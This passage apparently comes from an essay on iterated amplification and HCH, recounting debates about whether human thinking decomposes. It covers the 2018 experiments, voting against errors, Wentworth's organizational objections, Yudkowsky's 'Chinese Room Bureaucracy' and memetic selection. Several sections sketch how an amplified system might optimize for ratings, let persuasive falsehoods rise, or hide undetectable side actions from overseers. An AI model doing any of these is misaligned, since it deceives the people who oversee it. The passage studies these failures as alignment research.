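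The amplified runs also needed far less from the expert, only the calls to H listed above, because the rule for splitting questions is much simpler than the skill the model learns. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct examples, too many for an expert to write.

Christiano and colleagues remark that none of these decompositions is efficient when run directly as a recursive program. To find where an item is after 63 shuffles, the shuffling rule keeps halving the problem, but each half has to be worked out separately. This takes 63 lookups of single shuffles, as many as following the item one shuffle at a time. A pattern with six open positions splits into two patterns with five, then four with four, and so on, which makes 127 questions for one sum. The trained model answers either question in one go.

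Under the shortest-path rule, H looks for the first step from x to y by asking the model that same question. He then gets an alternative, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If only one of the two is really next to x, he keeps that one. If both are, he asks the model for their distances to y and keeps the closer. If this rule were run as a program, it would call itself on the same question forever. It works in training because the model always gives some answer, however poor, and H returns a slightly better one for it to learn. The training signal comes from this improvement and doesn't depend on the endless tree of calls ever reaching an answer, which is good evidence for the procedure reading's view of what matters.

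The results also show that the loop can be stable. In these tasks, the model helped to produce its own targets without drifting into confident nonsense. But the researchers chose puzzles that they already knew how to decompose, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The models were also tiny by later standards, reading facts two to eight symbols long from a vocabulary of at most thirty.

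### A model that learns to split

Writing decompositions by hand is slow, and people may not see how to split tasks that are far beyond them. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model to decompose tasks instead. This planner, a highly capable reasoning model, divides a task into pieces that an AI of roughly human ability can manage. The human-level AI solves each piece and scores the solution. The planner then combines the solutions, and a rule-based program checks whether the whole is correct. The planner's reward is the correctness score plus the sum of the scores for the pieces. People regularly retrain the human-level AI on tasks they can judge themselves, so that its scores reflect their values as those change.

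Nobody judges whether the assembled solution is what people want. The proposal therefore assumes what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, meaning that a planner trained to produce acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably. Their example shows how this can fail. An AI agent that has to book dinner for a group has three routines: ask one person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. In the right order, these produce one booking. But the agent might instead book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then look for one they all like. If six guests each name three restaurants, the agent makes eighteen bookings for one dinner, even though each routine works correctly.

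Mai and colleagues suggest three remedies. The designers could limit the structures the planner may build. Banning loops inside loops, for example, would have prevented the eighteen bookings. They could keep the pieces at about human difficulty, since simpler pieces push more of the logic into the assembly, where nobody checks it. Or they could show the human-level AI a summary of the complete solution. All this is a research plan, and the paper contains no experiments.

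The correctness check is a large assumption. A program can verify that a table is booked or that code runs, but no such program exists for economic policy, which is the sort of task Christiano and colleagues wanted amplification for. Without the check, the planner is rewarded only for the parts. Since the scores are added up, a planner could also score higher by producing forty trivial pieces than four useful ones, unless the designers correct for the number. In iterated amplification a person decides how to combine the answers, so human judgment covers the step that failed in the dinner example. The 2025 proposal spares people the hard work of splitting tasks, but it moves the unsupervised part of the job to the assembly. It still needs decomposition to succeed during training, because the planner gets no reward for pieces that the human-level AI can't handle.

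### How much has to split

The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking can be divided into short, largely independent pieces without losing what made it work. Training by amplification seems to need less. Christiano and colleagues ask only that the copies help at all, and would accept the 10 per cent improvement mentioned earlier. They compare the copies with a human organization, which can often do what no member could do alone. The copies have some advantages over human colleagues. They have no careers or rivalries to manage, they can work one after another if the job can't run in parallel, and it doesn't matter if the arrangement is wasteful.

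The "at all" condition is modest for a single round but becomes demanding over many. If every round made the system 10 per cent better on some scale, 25 rounds would make it almost eleven times as good, since 1.1^25 is about 10.8. That requires 25 successful improvements in a row, the later ones on questions far beyond the system's reach at the start. The organization analogy is better evidence for the early rounds than for the later ones, because no organization has ever had to coordinate assistants who were all much more capable than its manager.

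A discussion in 2021 produced two other statements of what is needed. Cotra had proposed that researchers practise on models that know more than the people training them, for instance by having non-experts train a model to give medical advice as good as if doctors had trained it. John Wentworth compared this to a business owner who knows what he wants from a contract but not the law, and has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what he wants. He thought centuries of practice had not produced a good solution. Rohin Shah replied that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert. Wentworth pointed out that iterated amplification offers many copies of the owner rather than a year of his time, and he saw no reason to expect the same result. Shah agreed that the two need not be literally equivalent. He said the argument for safety requires only something like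 the claim that a large team of copies of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert.

Cotra explained the intuition with a search for a house. She might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and judge each neighbourhood on dozens of features such as safety and price. If there are 200 cities with 24 neighbourhoods each, and 24 features to check, then 115,200 copies of her can each check one feature of one neighbourhood. Another 4,800 copies each read the 24 short reports on one neighbourhood and judge it as a whole, and a knockout tournament with 4,799 comparisons finds the best one. Each copy does only a short piece of work, but together they complete a search that would otherwise take her years.

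Wentworth concluded that the method was "basically assuming that problems factor". Cotra accepted a narrower version of this. She said that a larger alignment scheme has to split the question of how good the AI's proposed action is into manageable parts. H would only have to judge the model's design for the transport system, not produce one himself. Judging is often easier, because he can ask separately about the design's cost, its risks and the people it would leave out. It also suits training in which H scores answers instead of writing them.

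The house search splits well because safety and price mean much the same whatever the other features are, and because one person can keep 24 reports in mind. A contract is harder to split because a definition on page 2 can change what a liability clause on page 30 commits the owner to, and the copy who reads only page 30 has no reason to ask about that definition. A team could assign a copy to each of the 4,950 pairs in a 100-clause contract, but some loopholes depend on three or four clauses together. Cotra's narrower condition doesn't remove this problem, since someone who judges a finished contract has to find the same loopholes as someone who writes one. Christiano, who also took part, hoped that the result would resemble one person thinking for a long time and added, "We don't know if all will go well."

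Hubinger links the condition to whether a method is competitive, meaning that it produces a system about as capable and as cheap as one trained without it. If people can always break a task they can't solve into easier subtasks, a model trained by imitative amplification should be able to do whatever people want from advanced AI. But if some tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the model will fall short on those tasks. He adds that the condition has to hold only for the people who supply the training data, who may be well practised at splitting questions.

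### Three pictures of H

How much practice they need depends on who H is supposed to be. William Saunders, a researcher who worked on these ideas, described three possibilities.

In the first, H is Bob, hired through an online marketplace for small jobs. Bob sees one question, thinks briefly, and either asks subquestions or answers. The case for trusting the tree is that Bob means well, reasons as people do, and has to write everything he passes on in ordinary language that others can read.

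In the second picture, H is a lookup table, and there is no Bob. A team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions that they claim cover all human reasoning. For each question, they write the subquestions to ask and a short piece of code that combines the answers.

In the third picture, Bob returns with a manual. Alice's team has worked out how to decompose tasks safely and has run many experiments with people like him. Bob follows the manual, and he is there mainly because the full table would be too long to write. Saunders compares him to a trained translator, who can produce the German for any ten-word English sentence even though nobody could list all such sentences with their translations.

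Saunders thought that the safety of a large tree would have to come mostly from the work Alice's team did beforehand, because Bob's good intentions were not enough. A tree of well-meaning workers might hand control to a dangerous process, deliberately or by accident, without any of them considering the risk.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that this gives up much of what made Christiano's approach attractive. People had hoped that a system that learns to reason in ways humans endorse would cope with problems nobody had foreseen. But if Bob is only unpacking a table, Alice's team has to foresee every important problem of reasoning and solve it in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that Bob can still do things a table can't, such as understand a question with a typo, and that the team could add thousands of variants and sanity checks to a table. However, some safer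 versions of the scheme require each worker to see very little at a time, which leaves him little to notice and correct.

The three pictures place different demands on decomposition. If H is an untrained Bob, he has to break down whatever question arrives, when it arrives. With the table, decomposition has to succeed before training starts, and an unforeseen question has no entry. The training procedure also needs H to give useful help while the model is still weak, which favours small, simple questions, and these lose information. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that people often know how to interpret a request, or how to carry it out, without being able to say how they know. They can't fully apply such knowledge if they never see the whole task. Christiano's answer was to keep breaking tasks down and accept the loss. In effect, he wrote, H becomes an "impoverished overseer"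 who can respond only to the billion most common queries. This makes the procedure easier to carry out but makes decomposition matter more, because combining the small pieces has to restore the abilities H has lost.

### When the people in the tree make mistakes

Small pieces also mean many pieces, and each is a chance to go wrong. A four-level tree in which everyone asks ten subquestions has 1,111 nodes. Suppose that each person makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that any mistake anywhere spoils the final answer. The chance that an answer is right falls quickly with depth:

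one level: 0.99 = 99 per cent

two levels: 0.99^11 ≈ 90 per cent

three levels: 0.99^111 ≈ 33 per cent

four levels: 0.99^1,111 ≈ 0.0014 per cent

In iterated amplification, the levels of HCH correspond to rounds of training, so a model that learned from H's mistakes without correcting any would accumulate them from one round to the next.

The assumption that any mistake is fatal is too harsh for many questions. In Cotra's house search, a wrong report about parking in one neighbourhood out of 4,800 will rarely change which house she buys. In a proof, though, one false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it. H can also notice when answers don't fit together. In the 2018 experiments, he returned a question mark if the model's answers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

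Repetition helps far more, provided the mistakes are independent. If five people answer each question and the majority wins, at least three have to make the mistake for it to get through. With a 1 per cent error rate this happens about once in 100,000 questions:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

The chance that all 1,111 nodes are right is then about 99 per cent. The work rises only fivefold, to 5,555 answers, if the five people at each node share one set of subquestions. If each person instead asks ten subquestions of their own, and each subquestion goes to five more people, the total is 637,755 answers.

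Computer engineers have long relied on this idea. John von Neumann showed in 1952 that circuits of unreliable parts can compute reliably if the parts take majority votes. According to Yang (2024), *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*, the result requires each part to fail independently and with a sufficiently small probability.

Voting is harder for people answering open questions than for circuits. Christiano considered a version in which three copies of an agent discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. Two sound copies can outvote a bad one if they recognise each other's proposals as good. But suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. Three sound copies will usually give three different answers, and if they can't tell good answers from bad,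 voting doesn't reduce the 1 per cent chance of a bad result. The discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the problem. So amplification increases capability but reduces reliability, while voting increases reliability but reduces capability, and the procedure makes progress only if the two together improve both. Christiano thought this plausible but by no means certain.

Independence is the more serious difficulty, because every node in the tree holds the same person. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he has an urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies can guard against that, since two of them are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But a question whose wording misleads H will probably mislead all five copies who receive it, and they will agree on the wrong answer. Where H gets a kind of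 question wrong 60 per cent of the time, taking the majority answer of five copies raises the error rate to 68 per cent if the copies err independently.

Voting loses most of its benefit if the copies of H share even a small fraction of their mistakes. Suppose H still errs on 1 per cent of questions, and a tenth of those errors are ones every copy would make. Voting removes nearly all the others, but one shared mistake per thousand questions remains, and the chance that the whole tree is right drops from 99 per cent to about 33 per cent. Adding more copies of H would not raise that chance. A developer could give some of the questions to different people, who would have different blind spots, or have H phrase the same question in several ways, in the hope that one of them doesn't mislead him.

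## The view that decomposition fails and takes both readings with it

Voting and rephrasing protect against mistakes in single answers. Sceptics about HCH worry instead that the tree could fail even if every copy of H did his small job well. It might not be capable enough, because there are questions that no number of people could answer if each worked for an hour or a day. It might also be unsafe, because people who all mean well could still produce something harmful together.

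Either failure would be serious on both readings. If HCH gives bad answers, so does a model that predicts HCH perfectly. If people can't build good answers out of small pieces, a developer who trains a model on what they build gains nothing. But several of the sceptics' arguments weaken one reading much more than the other.

### Hessian-free optimization in one-day lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning powerful AI is very hard, wrote up his objections in March 2018, and Christiano replied to them. Christiano had challenged him to name something a system like HCH could never do. Yudkowsky responded by imagining clever people who start out knowing only arithmetic. Each lives for one day and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

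Training a network means changing its parameters to reduce its error. The gradient g gives the slope of the error for each parameter, so it shows which way is down. A better step also takes account of curvature, meaning how each slope changes as each parameter changes. These second derivatives fill a table called the Hessian. A network with a million parameters has a trillion of them, too many to work out and store. The Hessian-free method does without the table. To find the effect of the Hessian C on a direction v, it compares the gradient at the current parameters θ with the gradient a tiny distance ε along v:

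C·v ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

A series of such comparisons, in well-chosen directions, is enough to find a good step.

Yudkowsky admitted that hardly anyone used the Hessian-free method any more. He chose it because it has no everyday analogy. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone who didn't know calculus use the Hessian-free method in a design. Even if there were one, such a person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

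The people Yudkowsky imagines could do the subtraction and division in the line above. Inventing the method is harder, because somebody has to understand curvature, see that the table is too big, and realise that knowing its effect on a few directions would be enough. None of them lives long enough to get that far. They can leave notes, but each new person has to spend part of the day reading them. Yudkowsky could see such people succeeding only by operating, symbol by symbol, a program that was itself an advanced AI, and he compared them to an immortal dog trained to work a computer.

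Christiano thought the obvious way to settle the matter was to run an experiment, but inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so the experiment would have to test something else. He expected such systems to manage tasks that seemed to him even harder, and he wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky thought would fail. He guessed that a tree starting without calculus could arrive at general relativity, which shows how far apart their expectations were.

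The one-day limit comes from training. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, nobody could collect enough examples of H's work if each took a month. 24,000 calls would take 66 person-years at a day each, but 2,000 at a month each. On the definition reading, nobody has to do this work, so H could have thirty years instead of a day and learn calculus properly. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would have less trouble, and believed it could do good things.

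So the example counts mainly against the procedure. But if H were given decades, a developer would have hardly any examples of H's answers to train a model on. H would also have to live the kind of long, strange life that Christiano's 2012 proposal involved, and the objections to such lives would apply again.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments applies to both readings. He considers a neural network that plays Go and chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to start in the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second for longer, and repeat the process. If the original network stops improving at the level of a good amateur, the repeated training only reaches that level sooner, because it uses no results from real games to correct the network's play. HCH likewise can't give better answers than H would eventually settle on by thinking.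 Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks people eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even when they work in short sessions.

### The evidence from organizations

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that companies and governments split up hard thinking every day and do it badly, so nobody needs to guess how well people can do it. He called HCH "the Infinite Bureaucracy". He also cited an experiment in which the non-profit Ought had people pass programming puzzles along a chain, with poor results. He described the essay as a deliberately one-sided rant that conveyed his intuitions, and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

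Wentworth thinks that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he recounts a discussion about how large groups do big things. One person suggests dividing the problem so that each team needs to talk to the others about only a few things. A team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets might need to discuss little more than how to share the building space. The other person replies that this sounds great if you already have a good way to divide the problem. Wentworth says that anyone who could reliably find new divisions could make a great deal of money, so good divisions aren't scarce for lack of interest.

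He also thinks that some of the work can't be delegated. Suppose H knows nothing about bridges and receives two conflicting reports on whether a bridge is safe. If H can't tell an expert from an impressive fraud, H probably can't tell which advisers can, either. Conveying the question is also hard. A manager may explain the whole problem to a team of programmers, without dividing it, and they may still solve the wrong one because the written description didn't fully capture what the manager wanted. Nobody further down can correct this, since only the person at the top knows what the question was for.

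Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a related argument from his time on engineering teams. Ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could alone, but only if they keep explaining their work to each other until each understands much of what the others are doing. They need this overlap because abstractions leak, meaning that details one engineer thought the others could ignore turn out to matter. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear when someone notices that the users wanted something slightly different. Byrnes expects that a project would collapse if it replaced its ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

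He compares a person's knowledge to a meeting where the participants mostly stay silent. When someone proposes running the same Python program on Windows and Mac computers, a colleague who knows that the two systems write file paths differently speaks up. In HCH, that colleague has already handed in a report and left. Strong HCH helps somewhat, since its copies persist and H can ask them another question. But H has to realise there is something to ask, whereas the colleague in the meeting speaks up unprompted.

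Wentworth doesn't deny that people can split some problems well. He gives production lines and competitive markets as examples, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. His claim is that HCH as a main strategy for alignment needs nearly every problem to split, because a single piece that nobody can divide may spoil the whole. If a project had 50 parts and people could split each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, they could split all of them only about 8 per cent of the time:

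0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

That calculation is too pessimistic if H can find another plan that avoids the difficult part, as engineers often do. It is also more damaging to the larger ambitions for HCH than to a single round of training, which needs only some improvement on some questions.

Some commenters thought Wentworth had the facts about organizations wrong. One observed that the sale prices of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator are roughly proportional to their number of employees, and that nearly all those sold for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring more than hiring leads to success, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Even if hiring does lead to success, a hundred people have a hundred times as many working hours as one. HCH requires them to succeed without any of them doing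 a large part of the thinking, and a company's sale price doesn't show whether they did.

Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so a hundred people achieve ten times as much as one. A tree of 1.11 billion people would then achieve about 33,000 times as much as one person. That might be plenty for HCH as a definition, since wasted effort doesn't matter there and the total keeps growing. But the guess is based on teams of at most a hundred people, working on projects that teams could do, so we can infer little from it about problems that are hard to split.

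A commenter named Joe took this defence further. He accepted most of what Wentworth said about organizations but thought it mainly showed that HCH was inefficient. A tree could devote more than 99 per cent of its effort to checking. Instead of dividing a question at once, H could pass it unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams would try different approaches, criticise each other and fail more often than they succeeded. A tree that devoted a hundredth of its effort to the question itself would need a hundred times as many people, but that doesn't matter for a definition, which nobody has to run. Joe thought that iterated amplification couldn't support such elaborate arrangements, so he considered the argument from organizations a stronger objection to the procedure than to the definition.

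Wentworth replied that H has to know how to set all this up. If the answer to every problem is that H can do something about it, there is a long unwritten list of things that H must do, and that list should be part of the plan. Asking HCH to write the list doesn't help, because someone who doesn't know the right questions can't tell which ones are missing. Joe replied that a list certainly existed, and that this was why the scheme included a person. If anyone could write out all the requirements, nobody would need H. He had in mind a hand-picked team in the role of H. He wasn't sure it would take every necessary precaution, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong answer rather than admit its limits. The same question had divided Saunders and Wei Dai, who disagreed about how much Alice's team could prepare for Bob in advance.

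### What copies have that colleagues don't

Wei Dai doubted that Wentworth's evidence would carry over to HCH, because copies of one person differ from the employees of a company. Economists explain why firms exist and why markets waste resources by assuming that the people in them want different things. If everyone wanted the same thing, he argued, most of the waste in these models would vanish, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Unlike people in real organizations, copies of H would also have no reason to claim more credit than they deserve, and HCH has unlimited free labour for coordinating them.

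Wentworth had studied the same theories and come to a different conclusion. He thinks it is hard to work out whose contribution led to a good result, even when nobody cheats. A price, for example, gives people an incentive, but they also learn from it how much others value something, and they would need that information even if they all shared one goal. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people, who had plenty of trouble coordinating even though they mostly trusted each other. People also tend to hide evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and copies of H would do the same.

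Another commenter supported Wentworth's view that shared aims don't remove the work of finding out what others know. The commenter described a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They saved a great deal of negotiation by agreeing that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home.

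Wei Dai agreed that such work took a lot of labour but pointed out that this isn't a large problem for an infinite tree of free workers. He was sceptical about HCH himself, for this and other reasons. Still, he thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared aims and unlimited labour would not be enough. The amount of labour certainly matters for the procedure, where real people have to do the work. To show that the definition fails too, Wentworth needs his stronger claim that some judgments can't be delegated, however much labour is available. That claim looks most plausible for questions where nobody can check an expert's reasoning step by step.

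Rohin Shah gave three reasons why the comparison might mislead. Typical employees aren't really pursuing their organization's goals, whereas he imagines a model that simply tries to do the task. The developers also need to prepare only one model, since every position in the tree uses the same one. They could therefore work out a sophisticated protocol for the copies once, for all of them, while a company has to train each new employee. Finally, he pointed to sheer size. After 100 rounds in which each copy may ask two subquestions, the result approximates an organization of 2^100 agents:

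2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30

Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be any better than people at pursuing an organization's goals. He accepted that preparing a protocol once was a real advantage, but thought that if HCH depended on it, proposals should make it central and researchers should already be testing it on people. He rejected the argument from size because organizations seem to get worse as they grow, and the hope that something changes at enormous sizes could support almost any scheme.

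Shah largely accepted this last point. He said size is a reason for optimism only if a small team does at least slightly better than one person, a medium team slightly better than a small one, and so on. A tree with 21 levels and two subquestions per person has 2,097,151 people, about the size of the world's largest companies, so experience with organizations covers at most the first 21 of the 100 rounds. Shah expects the other 79 rounds to help because his copies would share aims and protocols, but nobody has observed a group like that at any size.

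The two also tried imagining trees of themselves. Shah thought a coalition of Rohins would do much better than one Rohin, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a tree of Johns would politely refuse to take part. He could imagine a large group of Johns doing fine, but mainly because it wouldn't use many of them. He also thought a small team of Johns would do far better than he does alone. But he distrusted such intuitions, because most people probably believe an organization of their own copies would work unusually well, and most of them are probably wrong.

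Another commenter argued that iterated amplification shouldn't be pictured as a fixed workforce, because the helpers improve with every round. An organization built from today's model may fail at a hard problem, but this does no harm as long as the next model is somewhat better. This is a fair point about the procedure, but it helps the definition less, because every copy there is an ordinary H, however many levels are below him.

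### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for handling the symbols to produce sensible answers in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because no part of it does. Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. The moral he draws is that if someone asks the room what it would like to order from a restaurant, the man's own taste in food has no influence on the reply.

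Yudkowsky applied this to HCH after asking Christiano what the slow system of many small agents would look like before any distillation. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass each other the phone numbers of other people, while nobody has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and thought Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

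He argued that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. A copy of H who multiplies two tables of numbers can't tell whether the product will go into a weather forecast or into a plan to deceive the person who asked the question. The copy can refuse a step or write down a different number, but he doesn't know when he should. So a group of good people can run a harmful program without any of them behaving badly.

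Together with the Hessian-free example, this leaves a defender of HCH with a dilemma. Yudkowsky doubts that the copies can do much using only methods they understand. If they instead run a powerful program they don't understand, they may become very capable, but their good intentions no longer protect anyone. A defender has to describe a third possibility, in which understanding is spread across many copies and each still knows enough to guide the work.

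Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the highest rating. He hopes to begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out harmful optimization, and that this would put everyone "back to square one".

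In Yudkowsky's example, the copies could generate thousands of candidate answers, keep those that other copies rated highest, then vary them and rate them again. This would add ability, but the winning answer might be one that is extremely good at getting high ratings from tired copies with only one day to live. To prevent this, H would have to avoid such searches and rely on safer ways of splitting a question. Christiano therefore saw a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to resolve it with simple tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed.

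His reply makes safety depend on how powerful the safe ways of splitting questions are. If they are powerful enough, the tree doesn't need a program that nobody in it understands. If they aren't, H must either give poor answers or risk using such a program. This choice arises on both readings. On the definition reading, a model that accurately predicts HCH will reproduce whatever a harmful program inside the tree would output. In the procedure, H reads only a few answers from the model below him, much like the man in the room, though the developers can examine the model between rounds.

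That examination matters because real models only imitate people approximately. Yudkowsky thought the most interesting idea in Christiano's work was that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. Exact imitation would avoid a common problem with training by reward. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send out a phone signal. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would not add such extras, and neither would a slightly less intelligent version of that programmer. But if we know only that people can't tell the imitation from a person, it could be doing anything that people can't detect.

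Imitating a person exactly may also take more ability than the person has. A human is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky inferred that a system that could imitate people exactly would probably have to be superintelligent, and that developers would need to trust it before the scheme could start.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he relied instead on a more capable overseer that could look into the weaker model's thinking, and on methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. He called both hard problems. He hoped to get the overseer by amplification, so if decomposition failed, the procedure would lose its main safety check as well as its ability. The definition reading has a similar difficulty, because a model able to predict HCH must already be very capable, and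 its users need some reason to believe that it reports its predictions honestly.

### Persuasive messages in a very large tree

Wentworth described another way for a tree of honest people to go wrong, which he called memetic selection. Someone far down the tree ignores his question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is gripping enough, the reader above passes it on, and so does the next. Each reader has to choose which messages to include in his own answer, so the ones that reach the top are those that people wanted to pass on, whether or not they were true.

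The size of the tree makes this selection severe. Take the ten-level tree with a billion people at the bottom, and suppose that one in a million of them writes such a message. That makes a thousand messages, and each has to get past eight readers before the person at the top sees it. If readers pass on an ordinary one a tenth of the time, its chance of arriving is one in 100 million. But suppose that one of the thousand is so gripping that nine readers in ten pass it on. Its chance is then

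0.9^8 ≈ 43 per cent,

which makes it about 43,000 times as likely to arrive as the other 999 put together. Nobody in the tree has to want this outcome. Each reader only makes one choice about what seems important.

The tree needs some selection of this kind, since a real discovery at the bottom also has to reach the top. The danger depends on how closely persuasiveness follows truth. In mathematics, a reader can ask for a proof and have other copies check every line. In politics or history, an argument may convince eight readers in a row because all eight are copies of the same person, with the same weaknesses.

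HCH as a definition is particularly exposed to memetic selection. Shrinking budgets stop the brainwashing text V from being a second solution to the equation, but memetic selection can still happen in a finite tree with exactly one answer. A perfect prediction of that answer would include the persuasive error. The procedure never generates a billion human answers from which a rare message could emerge. In 24,000 training examples, a message that one person in a million would write has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing. But the model could still learn more common habits of persuasion and strengthen them from round to round, since H builds his answers from whatever convinces him in the model's replies.

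Shah agreed that selection of this kind could become a major problem, but he knew of no good evidence that it makes real teams useless. Wentworth thought it already did considerable harm to our civilization. He expected, without much confidence, that copies of himself would watch for it, and he was more pessimistic about most other people.

Joe suggested that HCH was vulnerable because its copies so rarely test anything, and asked whether it would do better with people in a laboratory, who could run experiments on many of their subquestions. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. Experiments are easier to include in the procedure than in the definition, because a person who answers training questions can use a real laboratory. The copies of H in the definition are imaginary, so the definition would also have to specify what each of their experiments would have shown.

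## What "possible in principle" has to mean

People who defend HCH often say that hard questions can be split up in principle. That covers both the claim that a good way to split such a question exists and the claim that copies of H would find it.

The number 8,051, for example, isn't prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and H can confirm that in a minute. So the question of whether it is prime has an excellent decomposition into one multiplication, but this doesn't help H until somebody thinks of 83 and 97.

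HCH's answer is whatever the copies of H would actually write. If there is a perfect way to split a question but H would never think of it, HCH may get the question wrong, and a model that predicts HCH perfectly will then get it wrong too. If HCH is only a definition, nobody has to run the copies, so they can search for a good decomposition for much longer than they could in a real procedure. But as in the procedure, they can only find decompositions that H would think of.

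### Idealised debate and HCH

Rafael Harth separated the two claims in a series of posts trying to make the factored cognition hypothesis precise. In Rohin Shah's summary, Harth explains a statement s with a list of other statements and the claim that together they imply s. Each statement on the list can have its own explanation, and so on down a tree, until every branch ends in a statement that a human judge can verify.

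Harth then imagines an idealised debate. One debater gives an answer with an explanation, and the other picks whichever statement on the list he wants to see explained further. They continue until they reach a statement for the judge to check. The first debater wins only if the judge is very confident that this statement is true, and 80 per cent confidence isn't enough. If both debaters play perfectly, honesty wins under the first of these conditions, while HCH needs the second:

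Idealised debate: for every question, there is a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every final statement.

HCH: for every question, HCH returns the correct answer.

The condition for debate only requires that a tree exists, because perfect debaters would already know it, but in HCH the copies of H have to discover the tree. Shah notes that if an oracle told each copy the right decomposition, HCH would be much like the idealised debate.

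Harth was cautiously optimistic about debate but doubted that HCH would be superintelligent. As people learn a subject, they get better at splitting problems and replace their concepts with better ones. A copy of H who works for an hour and then stops has little chance to do either.

Shah was not convinced, because the copies could also try every possible decomposition. Harth's analysis leaves out this kind of brute force. Shah thinks that in a tree of a billion people or more, the reasoning would look nothing like one person's, and brute force would be much more feasible.

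For some questions, brute force is clearly enough. If 8,051 isn't prime, it has a prime factor below 90, so 24 copies can each test one of the 24 primes in that range. The same approach works for a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. H can divide the roughly 10^300 candidates into ten ranges and pass each to a copy, who divides it into ten again. After 300 levels, each copy has a single number to try. Nobody could run this search, but the definition allows it, so HCH's answer is correct.

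This works because H can list the candidates and a single copy can recognise the right one. Both tasks are harder when H has to choose an economic policy. A search through billions of arguments might only find the most persuasive one, as in Wentworth's memetic selection.

### Reachable policies and obstructions

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a way to state exactly how far repeated amplification can go. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input. Christiano considers the policies that developers can implement efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can represent. He writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that might arise in practice. A takes one second to respond, while Amp(A), the amplified version of A, may take a day, which is long enough for tens of thousands of calls to A.

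A policy C is reachable from A if there is a chain of efficient policies

A = B(0), B(1), …, B(k) = C, with Amp(B(i)) ⪰ B(i+1) at every step.

Each policy in the chain may be worse than the amplification of the one before it, which allows for losses in distillation. In the shuffling task, policies that can handle 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 shuffles form such a chain. Ideally, every efficient policy would be reachable from ∅, the trivial policy that never outputs anything.

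An obstruction divides the efficient policies into a lower and an upper part, so that amplifying a lower policy never produces a result that matches or beats an upper one. If some policy is not reachable from ∅, an obstruction must exist. Its lower part contains ∅ and everything reachable from it, and its upper part contains the rest. If amplifying a lower policy could match or beat an upper one, the upper one would be reachable too, and so would belong in the lower part. Conversely, if ∅ is in the lower part of an obstruction, no chain that starts from ∅ can get into the upper part, because one of its steps would have to go from a lower policy to an upper one, which the obstruction rules out. Christiano wanted researchers to work from both sides, looking for obstructions and for ways of amplifying that overcome them.

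Reachability also requires only that a chain exists, so a policy can be reachable even if a developer doesn't know which chain to follow. A commenter pointed out that the worse of two policies may be the better one to amplify. For example, a model that shows its working might make more mistakes than one that only gives answers, but be far more useful to H in the next round. The chain may need to go through the first model, but training for accuracy would select the second. The commenter didn't find the concept very useful without a method for choosing which policy to amplify, and thought one would be hard to find.

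### What copies of H can do together

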